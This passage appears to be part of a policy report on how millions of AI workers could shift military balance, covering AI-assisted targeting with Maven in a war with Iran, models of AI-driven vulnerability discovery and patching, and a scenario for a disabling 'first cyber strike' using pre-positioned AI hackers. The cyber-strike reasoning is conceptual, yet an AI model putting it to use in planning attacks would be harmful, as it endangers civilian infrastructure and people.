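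A hider may also need far fewer AI workers than a finder. An army with 10,000 vehicles could assign each one an AI worker to plan how to hide it, which would take a tenth of the smaller state's workforce in the two-state case. The larger state could assign five million analysts to the search, but the smaller one would still have all the deception planners it could use. It would be more likely to run short of decoys, fuel and places to hide than of planners.

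An enemy can most easily hide things that move or that it can copy cheaply. Refineries, bridges and airfields can't move, and their owner can do little more than obscure which parts are in use. Massed analysis should therefore help most against fixed targets, though it adds less if the attacker already has a complete list of them. Submarines and mobile nuclear missiles are much harder to find.

### Why local commanders would still decide

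Burdette and colleagues expect armed forces to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them. They expect this even though cheap AI analysts could give a general a separate staff for every company in the field, which might seem to favour central control. As ScienceBlog explains, they think the main constraint is information, not brainpower. A platoon may know that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming by another road. AI can help both reason, but neither can use what the other knows until someone passes it on.

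The strength of this argument depends on communications. If every soldier's camera sent clear video to a data centre, AI workers there could watch all of it, and headquarters would know much more of what the platoon knows. In a major war, however, the enemy would jam or cut many of those links, and some information would be out of date by the time anyone used it. A state that kept all its AI workers in distant data centres might then lose access to them where local commanders needed them most.

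China's armed forces are considering a similar choice. In a RAND article, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined how China's choice about mission command could affect a war with the United States. They found that Chinese military writers expect future warfare to demand more and more of human decision-makers. AI staff could ease that burden at headquarters or help junior officers act on their own.

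### Maven in the war with Iran

The most extensive evidence on AI-assisted targeting comes from the Maven Smart System, which displays data from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. In 2024, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

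On the first day of the war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for the strikes. An official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images.

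Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The average after the opening day was about 320 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, and later strikes depended on aircraft, munitions and how many worthwhile targets were left. The figures don't show how much of the pace was due to AI, and Chatham House said it was unclear exactly how the US military was using Maven in Iran.

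They also count targets hit, not targets correctly chosen. Published error rates are scarce. The Slop, a news website, cites Forbes for accuracy rates of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, but doesn't explain what the test measured. If the figures are right, Maven fell well short of human level on that task. Even at 84% accuracy, analysts would get 16,000 of every 100,000 identifications wrong.

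The best-documented mistake of the war involved a fixed target. On 28 February 2026 American missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

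The United States already had the information that could have prevented the strike. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, citing American media, reported that commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch on what had once been a military site. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information. Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

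More analysts might have helped a great deal in this case. If checking one target against recent images took four hours, 500 AI workers could have checked 1,000 targets in a day. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI checkers could still miss a warning stored in a database they can't read. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) had recommended that US Air Force analysts learn to anticipate how AI systems fail, and that the service guard against the loss of human skills.

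An earlier strike shows that commanders can find more objects without knowing what they are. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use reduced civilian harm, but the number of strikes it assisted remains classified, so nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate.

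## Millions of AI hackers and defenders

Hacking is the job in which two states' AI workers would come closest to fighting each other. One side's workers look for ways into the other side's computers, and the other side's workers try to close them first. Drone operators need airframes and analysts need satellites, but hackers need neither. However, both sides search for the same limited number of software flaws, and attackers can't use a flaw that the defender has fixed.

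### Vulnerabilities and zero-days

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its makers did not intend, such as read private files or take control of the machine. When the makers learn of a flaw, they can write a correction, called a patch, which protects users once they install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers and users do not know about, so no patch exists. Governments are believed to keep secret stocks of them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows.

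AI has made such flaws much easier to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

### A race to find the same flaws

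What happens when both sides get better at finding flaws? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, answered with a simple model. A program contains *N* flaws. The attacker works hard enough to find *A* of them, and the defender works hard enough to find *D*. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed:

zero-days held = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

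The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, so the defender will have missed the same share of the flaws the attacker finds. It also assumes that the number of flaws each side finds rises in proportion to its effort until it has found them all, and that no new flaws appear.

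Suppose the program has ten flaws and both sides increase their efforts equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the defender knows of so few flaws that nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. The attacker's number of zero-days peaks at 2.5, when each side finds five flaws. After that, the attacker loses more zero-days to the defender's discoveries than it gains from its own, and it has none left when each side finds all ten.

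Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws and the attacker finds all of them. If the defender finds 100, the attacker has 900 zero-days. If the defender raises its total to 900, the attacker's falls to 100, and adding hackers can't raise it. The next table shows how much a tenfold lead in effort matters at different stages.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days with equal effort | Zero-days with ten times the defender's effort |
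|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 100 | 90 | 900 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the defender has found few flaws, ten times the effort gives the attacker ten times as many zero-days. When the defender has found half the flaws, it only doubles the attacker's zero-days, and when the defender has found 900, it adds just 10. In the last four rows, a hundredfold lead would be no better than a tenfold one, because an attacker with ten times the defender's effort has already found every flaw.

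The defender still has to find nearly all of the flaws to be safe. If four zero-days are enough for an attack like Stuxnet, the defender must find at least 997 of the 1,000 flaws to leave the attacker with fewer than four.

### The conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

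1. Local defence superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing at a weak point that the defender covers fully.
2. Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every weak point fully.
3. Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one weak point much better than the defender does.
4. Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something worthwhile if it succeeds at even one point.

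In software, the weak points are flaws, and defenders cover a flaw by finding it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find the pattern in a model of a ground invasion, where the weak points are stretches of the front.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. About 9% of the missiles get through, which is 9 out of 100 or 90 out of 1,000. If both sides grow, only the attacker benefits unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors, and they would get in one another's way long before then. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that drone swarms will follow the offensive-then-defensive pattern.

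### New code, shared finds and public patches

Real software keeps changing, and changes can add flaws. Suppose a program gains 50 new flaws a month, and each month the defender finds and fixes a constant share of the flaws present. If that share is 10%, the number left after each month's fixes settles at 450. At 50% it settles at 50, and at 90% at about six. The defender never finishes, but if it works quickly enough, it can leave the attacker few flaws to exploit. Even a bug fix can introduce a new vulnerability, as Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, so some of the defender's work creates more.

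The assumption that the two sides search independently is also doubtful when both run copies of the same AI. If each side independently finds 100 of 1,000 flaws, the attacker should have about 90 zero-days, but if the defender has also found 80 of the attacker's 100, the attacker has only 20. The shared blind spots that make a million copies poor at judging one question help the defender here. A state could try to avoid the overlap by searching with a different model, which might help it more than another million copies of the first.

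Earlier research suggested that attackers rarely rediscovered the flaws that defenders found, though Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the evidence inconclusive. AI may be making such rediscovery more common. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck noticed that developers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them. One was in the encryption library OpenSSL, where another group, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

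Public patches also help the side with fewer AI workers. Rival states run much of the same commercial and open-source software, so a patch that American AI workers write for Linux protects Chinese servers too. The state with more AI workers could keep the flaws it finds secret, but its own hospitals and power companies would then stay exposed to anyone else who found them. The owner of specialised military software has to search it without outside help, although an attacker also has to obtain a copy before it can search thoroughly.

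### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to check the report, write a patch and test it, and then every user has to install it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, has produced the best public record of how slowly software vulnerabilities can get fixed. The project gives security researchers access to the company's most capable models to find and fix them, and Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws it reports to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

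| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a stricter count. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

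According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*, the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while 217 includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Neither includes the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain VulnCheck's sharp tone. On either count, though, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

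The main bottleneck is human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". Its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. When reports go out without that review, the work of checking them falls on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

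Human-level AI might remove much of this bottleneck, because by definition it could check a report as well as a skilled reviewer. Careful checking seems to help. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted scanning service that verifies each finding before reporting it, says 80% of its 120 reports have led to a fix. But AI workers cannot install a patch on a warship's computer while the crew is using it, or make a hospital accept the downtime.

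A small change to the model shows how much repair matters. Let *f* be the share of the defender's finds that users have actually patched. The number of flaws the attacker can use is then:

usable flaws = min(*N*, *A*) × (1 − *f* × min(*N*, *D*) ÷ *N*)

In the earlier case, the attacker finds all 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 900. If the defender fixes everything it finds, 100 usable flaws remain. If it fixes 80%, 280 remain, and if it fixes 12%, 892 remain. When both sides grow equally and the defender fixes less than half of the flaws it finds (*f* < 0.5), the number of flaws the attacker can use keeps rising until each side has found everything. Such a defender never reaches the defensive phase, however many AI workers it assigns to searching.

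### Where 2026 falls on the curve

By mid-November 2026, the organizations that catalogue software vulnerabilities had recorded more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

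If the total number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, here from roughly 670 to 1,400. Part of the increase is due to more organisations being able to issue vulnerability numbers. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, this does not affect lists of flaws that attackers have used. Those lists have also grown. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the US government's list by 27 November, 45% more than in 2025.

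Attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that AI was helping researchers more than attackers. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers had exploited only two of the 442 numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. But public lists cover only the attacks that someone has noticed, so they would omit any zero-days that an intelligence agency was holding in reserve for a war.

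The overlap between searches gives a rough idea of how far the race has gone. In the model, the share of one side's finds that others already know about equals the share of all flaws that those others have found. Growth stops favouring an equally matched attacker when that share reaches 50%. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,670 of the 7,349 entries in its ledger, or 23%, as duplicates. Defenders have probably found less than 23% of all flaws, because some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, and because different AI systems tend to find the same flaws, which increases the overlap.

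On this evidence, most software is still in the phase that favours attackers, and slow patching may keep it there longer than the original model implies. Particular programs could still reach the defensive phase. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that it will eventually be feasible to find and patch every vulnerability in a piece of software. A well-funded browser maker will probably reach that point long before the supplier of a port's crane-control system.

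### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about attack and defence fits only companies such as Google, which invest heavily in security and can act on new research quickly. Most companies are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

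This neglect has been fairly safe because skilled hackers are scarce. Suppose breaking into a small haulage firm costs $5,000 in labour and brings in $1,000 on average, so no criminal bothers. If an AI worker can do the same job for $100, the firm becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone conclude that the need for human labour has limited the number of attacks more than any lack of vulnerable victims. This may also explain why attackers have used so few of the new flaws.

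A state at war doesn't need to make a profit, but it too has had few enough hackers that it had to reserve them for important targets. With a million AI hackers, it could also attack the haulage firms, port operators and parts suppliers that an army depends on. It might not need any zero-days, because flaws with published patches would be enough where companies hadn't installed them.

Attackers can move much faster than these organisations. OpenEMR is a free medical-records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that a batch of OpenEMR flaws received vulnerability numbers on 8 November 2026, and attackers began exploiting five of those flaws within 24 hours. VulnCheck saw this on its decoy systems in seven countries, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. Even a company that met the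 two-week standard would have been exposed for most of those two weeks.

Large organisations give small ones some protection. When Apple or Google fixes a security flaw in its products, many customers benefit with little effort of their own. A government could extend this protection by using its AI workers to find and repair weaknesses at thousands of small suppliers, if the suppliers give them access.

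### Eighteen arguments about attack and defence

Cyber conflict involves more than finding and patching flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and examines how AI might change each.

An attacker may need to succeed only once and can choose the target and the moment, and a single flaw in common software can expose many victims. Defenders also have to keep their systems running reliably while they secure them, and they tend to have more bureaucracy. But defenders decide how to build their networks, can watch what happens inside them and can recover from damage. An attacker may have to get through several layers of protection, which takes time, and a serious attack risks escalation.

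A lead in AI workers would affect some of the nine defensive arguments far more than others. One is that defenders outnumber attackers, and a state with ten million AI hackers might reverse that. The state could also make up for the slowness of each attack by running thousands at once. But extra hackers would not give it the power to redesign or unplug the victim's network, as the victim can, and they would not stop the victim from retaliating with missiles.

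Lohn considered another 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict and concluded that AI should help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. He describes these assessments as preliminary. They don't weight the arguments, so a count of nine against nine does not show that the two sides are evenly matched.

### A disabling first strike

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike", so effective that the victim could not strike back through cyberspace. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing that it had the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% in the field. That is a higher standard than the skilled worker assumed in this report, but it is still a human one,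 and much of the example's force comes from the number of programmers.

The idea is most convincing if the attacker prepares in secret during peacetime. Its AI workers search the software that the rival's forces and industries use, and find nearly all the flaws while the rival has found few. They then break into networks and wait. Extra hackers explore a single network only a little faster, but they can explore many networks at once. An attacker with a million AI hackers could assign a hundred to each of 10,000 networks, which no human force could do.

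When ordered to attack, the AI hackers disable all their targets at once, and the rival might have no warning. If the rival's specialists can restore 100 networks a day, recovery takes ten days after an attack on 1,000 networks and a hundred days after an attack on 10,000. The attacker would probably begin with the rival's own hacking units and the data centres that run its AI workers, to stop them from repairing the damage and retaliating.

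Disabling *all* retaliation would be very hard, however. Suppose the rival has 200 separate teams or systems that could launch a cyberattack, and the strike has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all 200 is only about 13%. Raising the chance for each to 99.9% raises the overall chance to about 82%. A flaw common to all 200 would improve the attacker's odds, but a rival that expected such a strike could give some teams different software and keep others offline.

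Isolated networks are a more basic obstacle. Many military and industrial systems have no connection to the internet, so a hacker in a distant data centre cannot reach them directly. Someone has to carry the malicious code inside, tamper with equipment before delivery or recruit an insider. AI workers can help plan such operations but not carry them out. Isolation is inconvenient and often imperfect, because even isolated machines need updates and maintenance. Isolation also doesn't protect the railways, ports and telephone networks that an army shares with civilians.

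An attacker that gets in still has to turn access into a lasting military effect. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University found in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and set back Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was intelligence. To sabotage centrifuges, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers ran them, and much of that knowledge existed only in the engineers' heads.

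AI workers would weaken this reply but not refute it. Slayton also found that skilled labour accounted for most of the costs on both sides, so a state with millions of AI workers would have cheap hackers and engineering advice. But it would still need human spies to learn what nobody had written down, and the victim could still restore its systems from backups or run some of them by hand once it understood the attack.

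A cyberattack with temporary effects can still matter if troops are ready to take advantage of it. An army that could not move fuel or ammunition by rail for five days might lose a bridge or a port it would otherwise have held. The cyberattack would then be the first step in a conventional invasion, and its value would depend on the invading forces.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the sceptics. Lohn notes that cyber operations played a somewhat limited role in Russia's invasion and that Russia preferred conventional weapons, which suggests that hacking offers an attacker less than many people believed. Physical damage is also harder to undo, since restoring software from a backup can't rebuild a refinery that drones have hit. But Russia began the war with a limited number of human hackers, so its experience is weak evidence of what a million AI hackers could do against an opponent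 that had found only a tenth of its own flaws.

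## Turning cognitive labour into weapons and fighting power

To exploit a cyberattack, an army needs missiles, vehicles and trained soldiers, which come from factories, test ranges and training grounds. AI workers can do much of the desk work involved, including engineering design, software, contracts and production planning, but they cannot fire a test missile, assemble an engine or drill a battalion. The second premise, that AI labour converts into military output, therefore depends on how much of the effort is desk work and how long the rest takes.

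### The bottleneck formula

The limit on the targeting job that had to wait for a satellite also applies to whole projects. If a share *s* of the work cannot go any faster, and AI workers do the rest *k* times as fast, the project speeds up by:

gain = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/*s*. If physical testing and production take 30% of a weapon programme's time, no amount of AI labour can make the programme more than 3.3 times as fast. The table shows this for a missile that would normally take ten years, seven of desk work and three of physical work.

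| Speed of desk work | Time to finish | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times normal | 3.7 years | 2.7 |
| 100 times normal | 3.07 years | 3.26 |
| Unlimited | 3 years | 3.33 |

The first tenfold increase in the speed of desk work saves more than six years, the second saves less than eight months, and a third would save about three weeks. Even on the generous assumption that desk work speeds up in proportion to the number of AI workers, a state working at 1,000 times normal speed would finish its missile only about eight months before a rival working at ten times normal speed. That could matter if a war started during those months, but it is a small gain from having a hundred times as many AI workers.

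The state could also use its extra AI workers to design more missiles at once. This helps less if the missiles all need the same facilities. A test range that can handle six new designs a year will still test only six if AI teams submit sixty, although the state could pick the most promising six.

Real-world values of *s* are hard to find. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Steckler (2026) cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation take up 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. If they took up the same shares of development time, and nothing else held up the work, the maximum speedup would be 4.8 times for aircraft and 6.7 times for guided weapons. Building prototypes and setting up production also take time, so the true limits are probably lower.

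The share of time saved can also differ a great deal from the share of cost saved. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It first flew a year later but was not ready for operations until 2019. If nothing could have shortened the six years after the first flight, unlimited desk labour would have saved at most about a year, a speedup of less than 1.2 times. But some of those six years went on further development, which AI engineers could have sped up.

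### Shortening the tests

AI researchers might also reduce *s*. If better preparation halved the missile's three years of physical work, it would save 18 months, far more than the state could save by increasing its AI workforce from a hundred times normal to a thousand. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and so improve the design of the next experiment.

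THAAD, an American missile defence system, shows how much time poor preparation can waste. The army did not field it until 2008, 16 years after the contract, partly because of years of failed tests. Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. Thousands of AI engineers checking every drawing and inspection record might have caught some of the faults before launch. But using AI only to design faster could repeat the rushed development that Lockheed blamed.

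Better analysis helps less when a test is meant to measure reliability. A missile that fails one launch in ten has about a 12% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, and about a 1.5% chance of passing 40. To be confident in the missile, an army has to run more test launches or rely on a simulation, which engineers can only confirm is accurate by comparing it with real launches.

### How numbers can become quality

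Large numbers of AI researchers could also design better weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask what the Allies could have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers or Leo Szilards instead of one of each. Those two were far more capable than a typical skilled worker, but ten million competent engineers could also benefit a state by pursuing thousands of ideas for missile seekers, batteries, armour and jammers in parallel, even if most of the ideas failed.

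Governments already turn research labour into better weapons. Pruet and colleagues report that the United States spent about $78 billion on defence research and development in 2016, more than seven times the combined spending of all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

If AI researchers do the same, the phrase "numbers rather than quality" describes only the AI workers. A state whose missiles fly twice as far as its rival's has an advantage in quality, even if it gained that advantage by employing more researchers of the same ability. In the two-state case, both sides start with equal weapons, but after a few years the state with more AI workers might have better ones. It would then no longer be relying on numbers to overcome quality.

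The size of that advantage depends on the kind of fighting. Under Lanchester's square law, research that doubles each drone's effectiveness adds as much fighting strength as having about 41% more drones, so doubling factory output adds more. Under the linear law, both doublings add the same amount. A single breakthrough, such as a reliable way to detect submarines, could matter much more than either.

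Designers also depend on industry. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos. More physicists might have identified the best production methods sooner, but the project would still have had to build the plants.

Rivals can also copy a good design. Steckler reports that LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, came from a company with possibly as few as fifteen employees and was flying in combat less than a year after the company won its contract. A stealth aircraft would be much harder to copy. The state with more AI researchers would probably keep its lead longest in weapons that are hard to manufacture, but AI workers can also speed up production of those weapons the least.

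### More code and more untested ideas

Civilian work offers some evidence on how much cheap cognitive labour adds to final output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

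| Output per developer | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that, in four app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had trouble finding them.

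Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and this human effort at 0.25. The elasticity, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero no replacement is possible. For a single stage of production, with human effort fixed and AI output multiplied by *k*, a standard version of such a model gives:

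gain = (*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *s* is the weight of human effort. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the equation becomes the bottleneck formula. When *σ* is 0.25, *ρ* is −3 and the maximum gain falls from 1/*s* to the cube root of 1/*s*. With *s* at 30%, unlimited AI output would then raise final output by only about 50%, instead of more than tripling it. Nobody has estimated *σ* for weapons development, but the example shows that the bottleneck formula can be too optimistic.

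Scientists report a similar bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

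Discovery can continue while the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. A laboratory could test twice as many ideas as before and still fall behind if AI helped it think of four times as many. The survey did not measure whether the waiting hypotheses were good. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the study drew on academics who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan.

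Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), as reported in 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), presents scenarios in which AI takes over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. By the bottleneck formula, removing 38% of the hours lets the same scientists finish about 1.6 times as many studies, and removing 52% lets them finish about 2.1 times as many. Automating the whole research process would raise output 16-fold. Even in this scenario, a hundredfold increase in researchers would not produce a hundredfold increase in results.

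### From civilian work to war

The software study probably understates what human-level AI could do for an army. The main bottleneck it found was human review, which human-level AI could take over. An army can also order its units to install a program instead of having to win customers. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and their data leave out programs that organisations write for internal use, which are closer to military software.

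The scientists' backlog is a better guide to weapons development. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. Fields that can test ideas on a computer, such as encryption software, can complete the whole research cycle there, but in physical fields, such as rocket motor design, checking an AI's prediction means doing the experiment.

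In war, unlike in most laboratory research, an enemy tries to make the results wrong. A drone that passes every test in Arizona may fail against a jammer that nobody at the test range knew about. The American Switchblade drone struggled in Ukraine because its earlier tests had not prepared it for the sophisticated jamming there.

### Parts and factories

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the American armed forces' adoption of AI. Manufacturing is among the hardest problems. The United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and China is on course to control the world market for the simpler chips that drones use for flight control and communications.

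One manufacturer said that drones cost "literally 100 times" as much to build in the United States, because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. This may be an exaggeration. A Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker $500 a month, while comparable Americans earn more than $5,000. A tenfold difference in wages alone could not explain a hundredfold difference in cost, so parts would have to account for much of the rest.

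AI engineers could redesign drones around the parts available, find other suppliers and plan new production lines. But a new battery plant takes time to build even when the plans are ready, and some components for unmanned ships have only two or three suppliers in the world.

Building more data centres can slow weapons production. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which makes unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete for engines with data centre builders, who use them in generators. A state that adds computing power to run more AI workers may therefore wait longer for its ships.

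### Learning to fight with new weapons

A delivered weapon adds little until soldiers know how to use it. In 2006 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with drones in Iraq, and the colonel in charge said this raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. The unit kept experimenting and chose its aircraft to suit each mission. From 2014 the army tried a more rigid pairing of Apaches with an older drone, the Shadow. The Shadow took longer to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle.

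Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the army continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. AI analysts could have identified the problem quickly, but the crews already knew about it and had no effective way to make senior officers listen.

The Replicator programme had trouble both buying drones and preparing units to use them. It began in 2023 and aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. The Pentagon supplied no new doctrine with the systems, so units had no guidance on how to fight with them.

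Training also takes time. Operators of the US Army's larger drones need at least a year of training before real missions. AI pilots would remove some of this need, but mechanics, planners and commanders would still have to learn to work with them. AI instructors could give every soldier private lessons, though a battalion also has to practise in the field, where mistakes in timing and communication show up.

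Supply problems grow with the number of drones. An American company told Steckler that the catapults used in Ukraine to launch medium-sized and larger drones break after about twenty launches. At that rate, 1,000 launches would break about 50 catapults. Even if AI planners could forecast the demand for replacements exactly, the army would still need people to make, transport and repair the catapults.

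The need for human approval probably limits the number of strikes less than it first appears. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Even if each clearance occupied one officer for the whole wait, approving 1,000 strikes a day would take about ten officers working eight-hour shifts with the Iraq wait and 125 with the Afghanistan wait. A large military could find that many, although officers who approve a strike every five minutes may not check each one carefully.

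### What a major war would speed up

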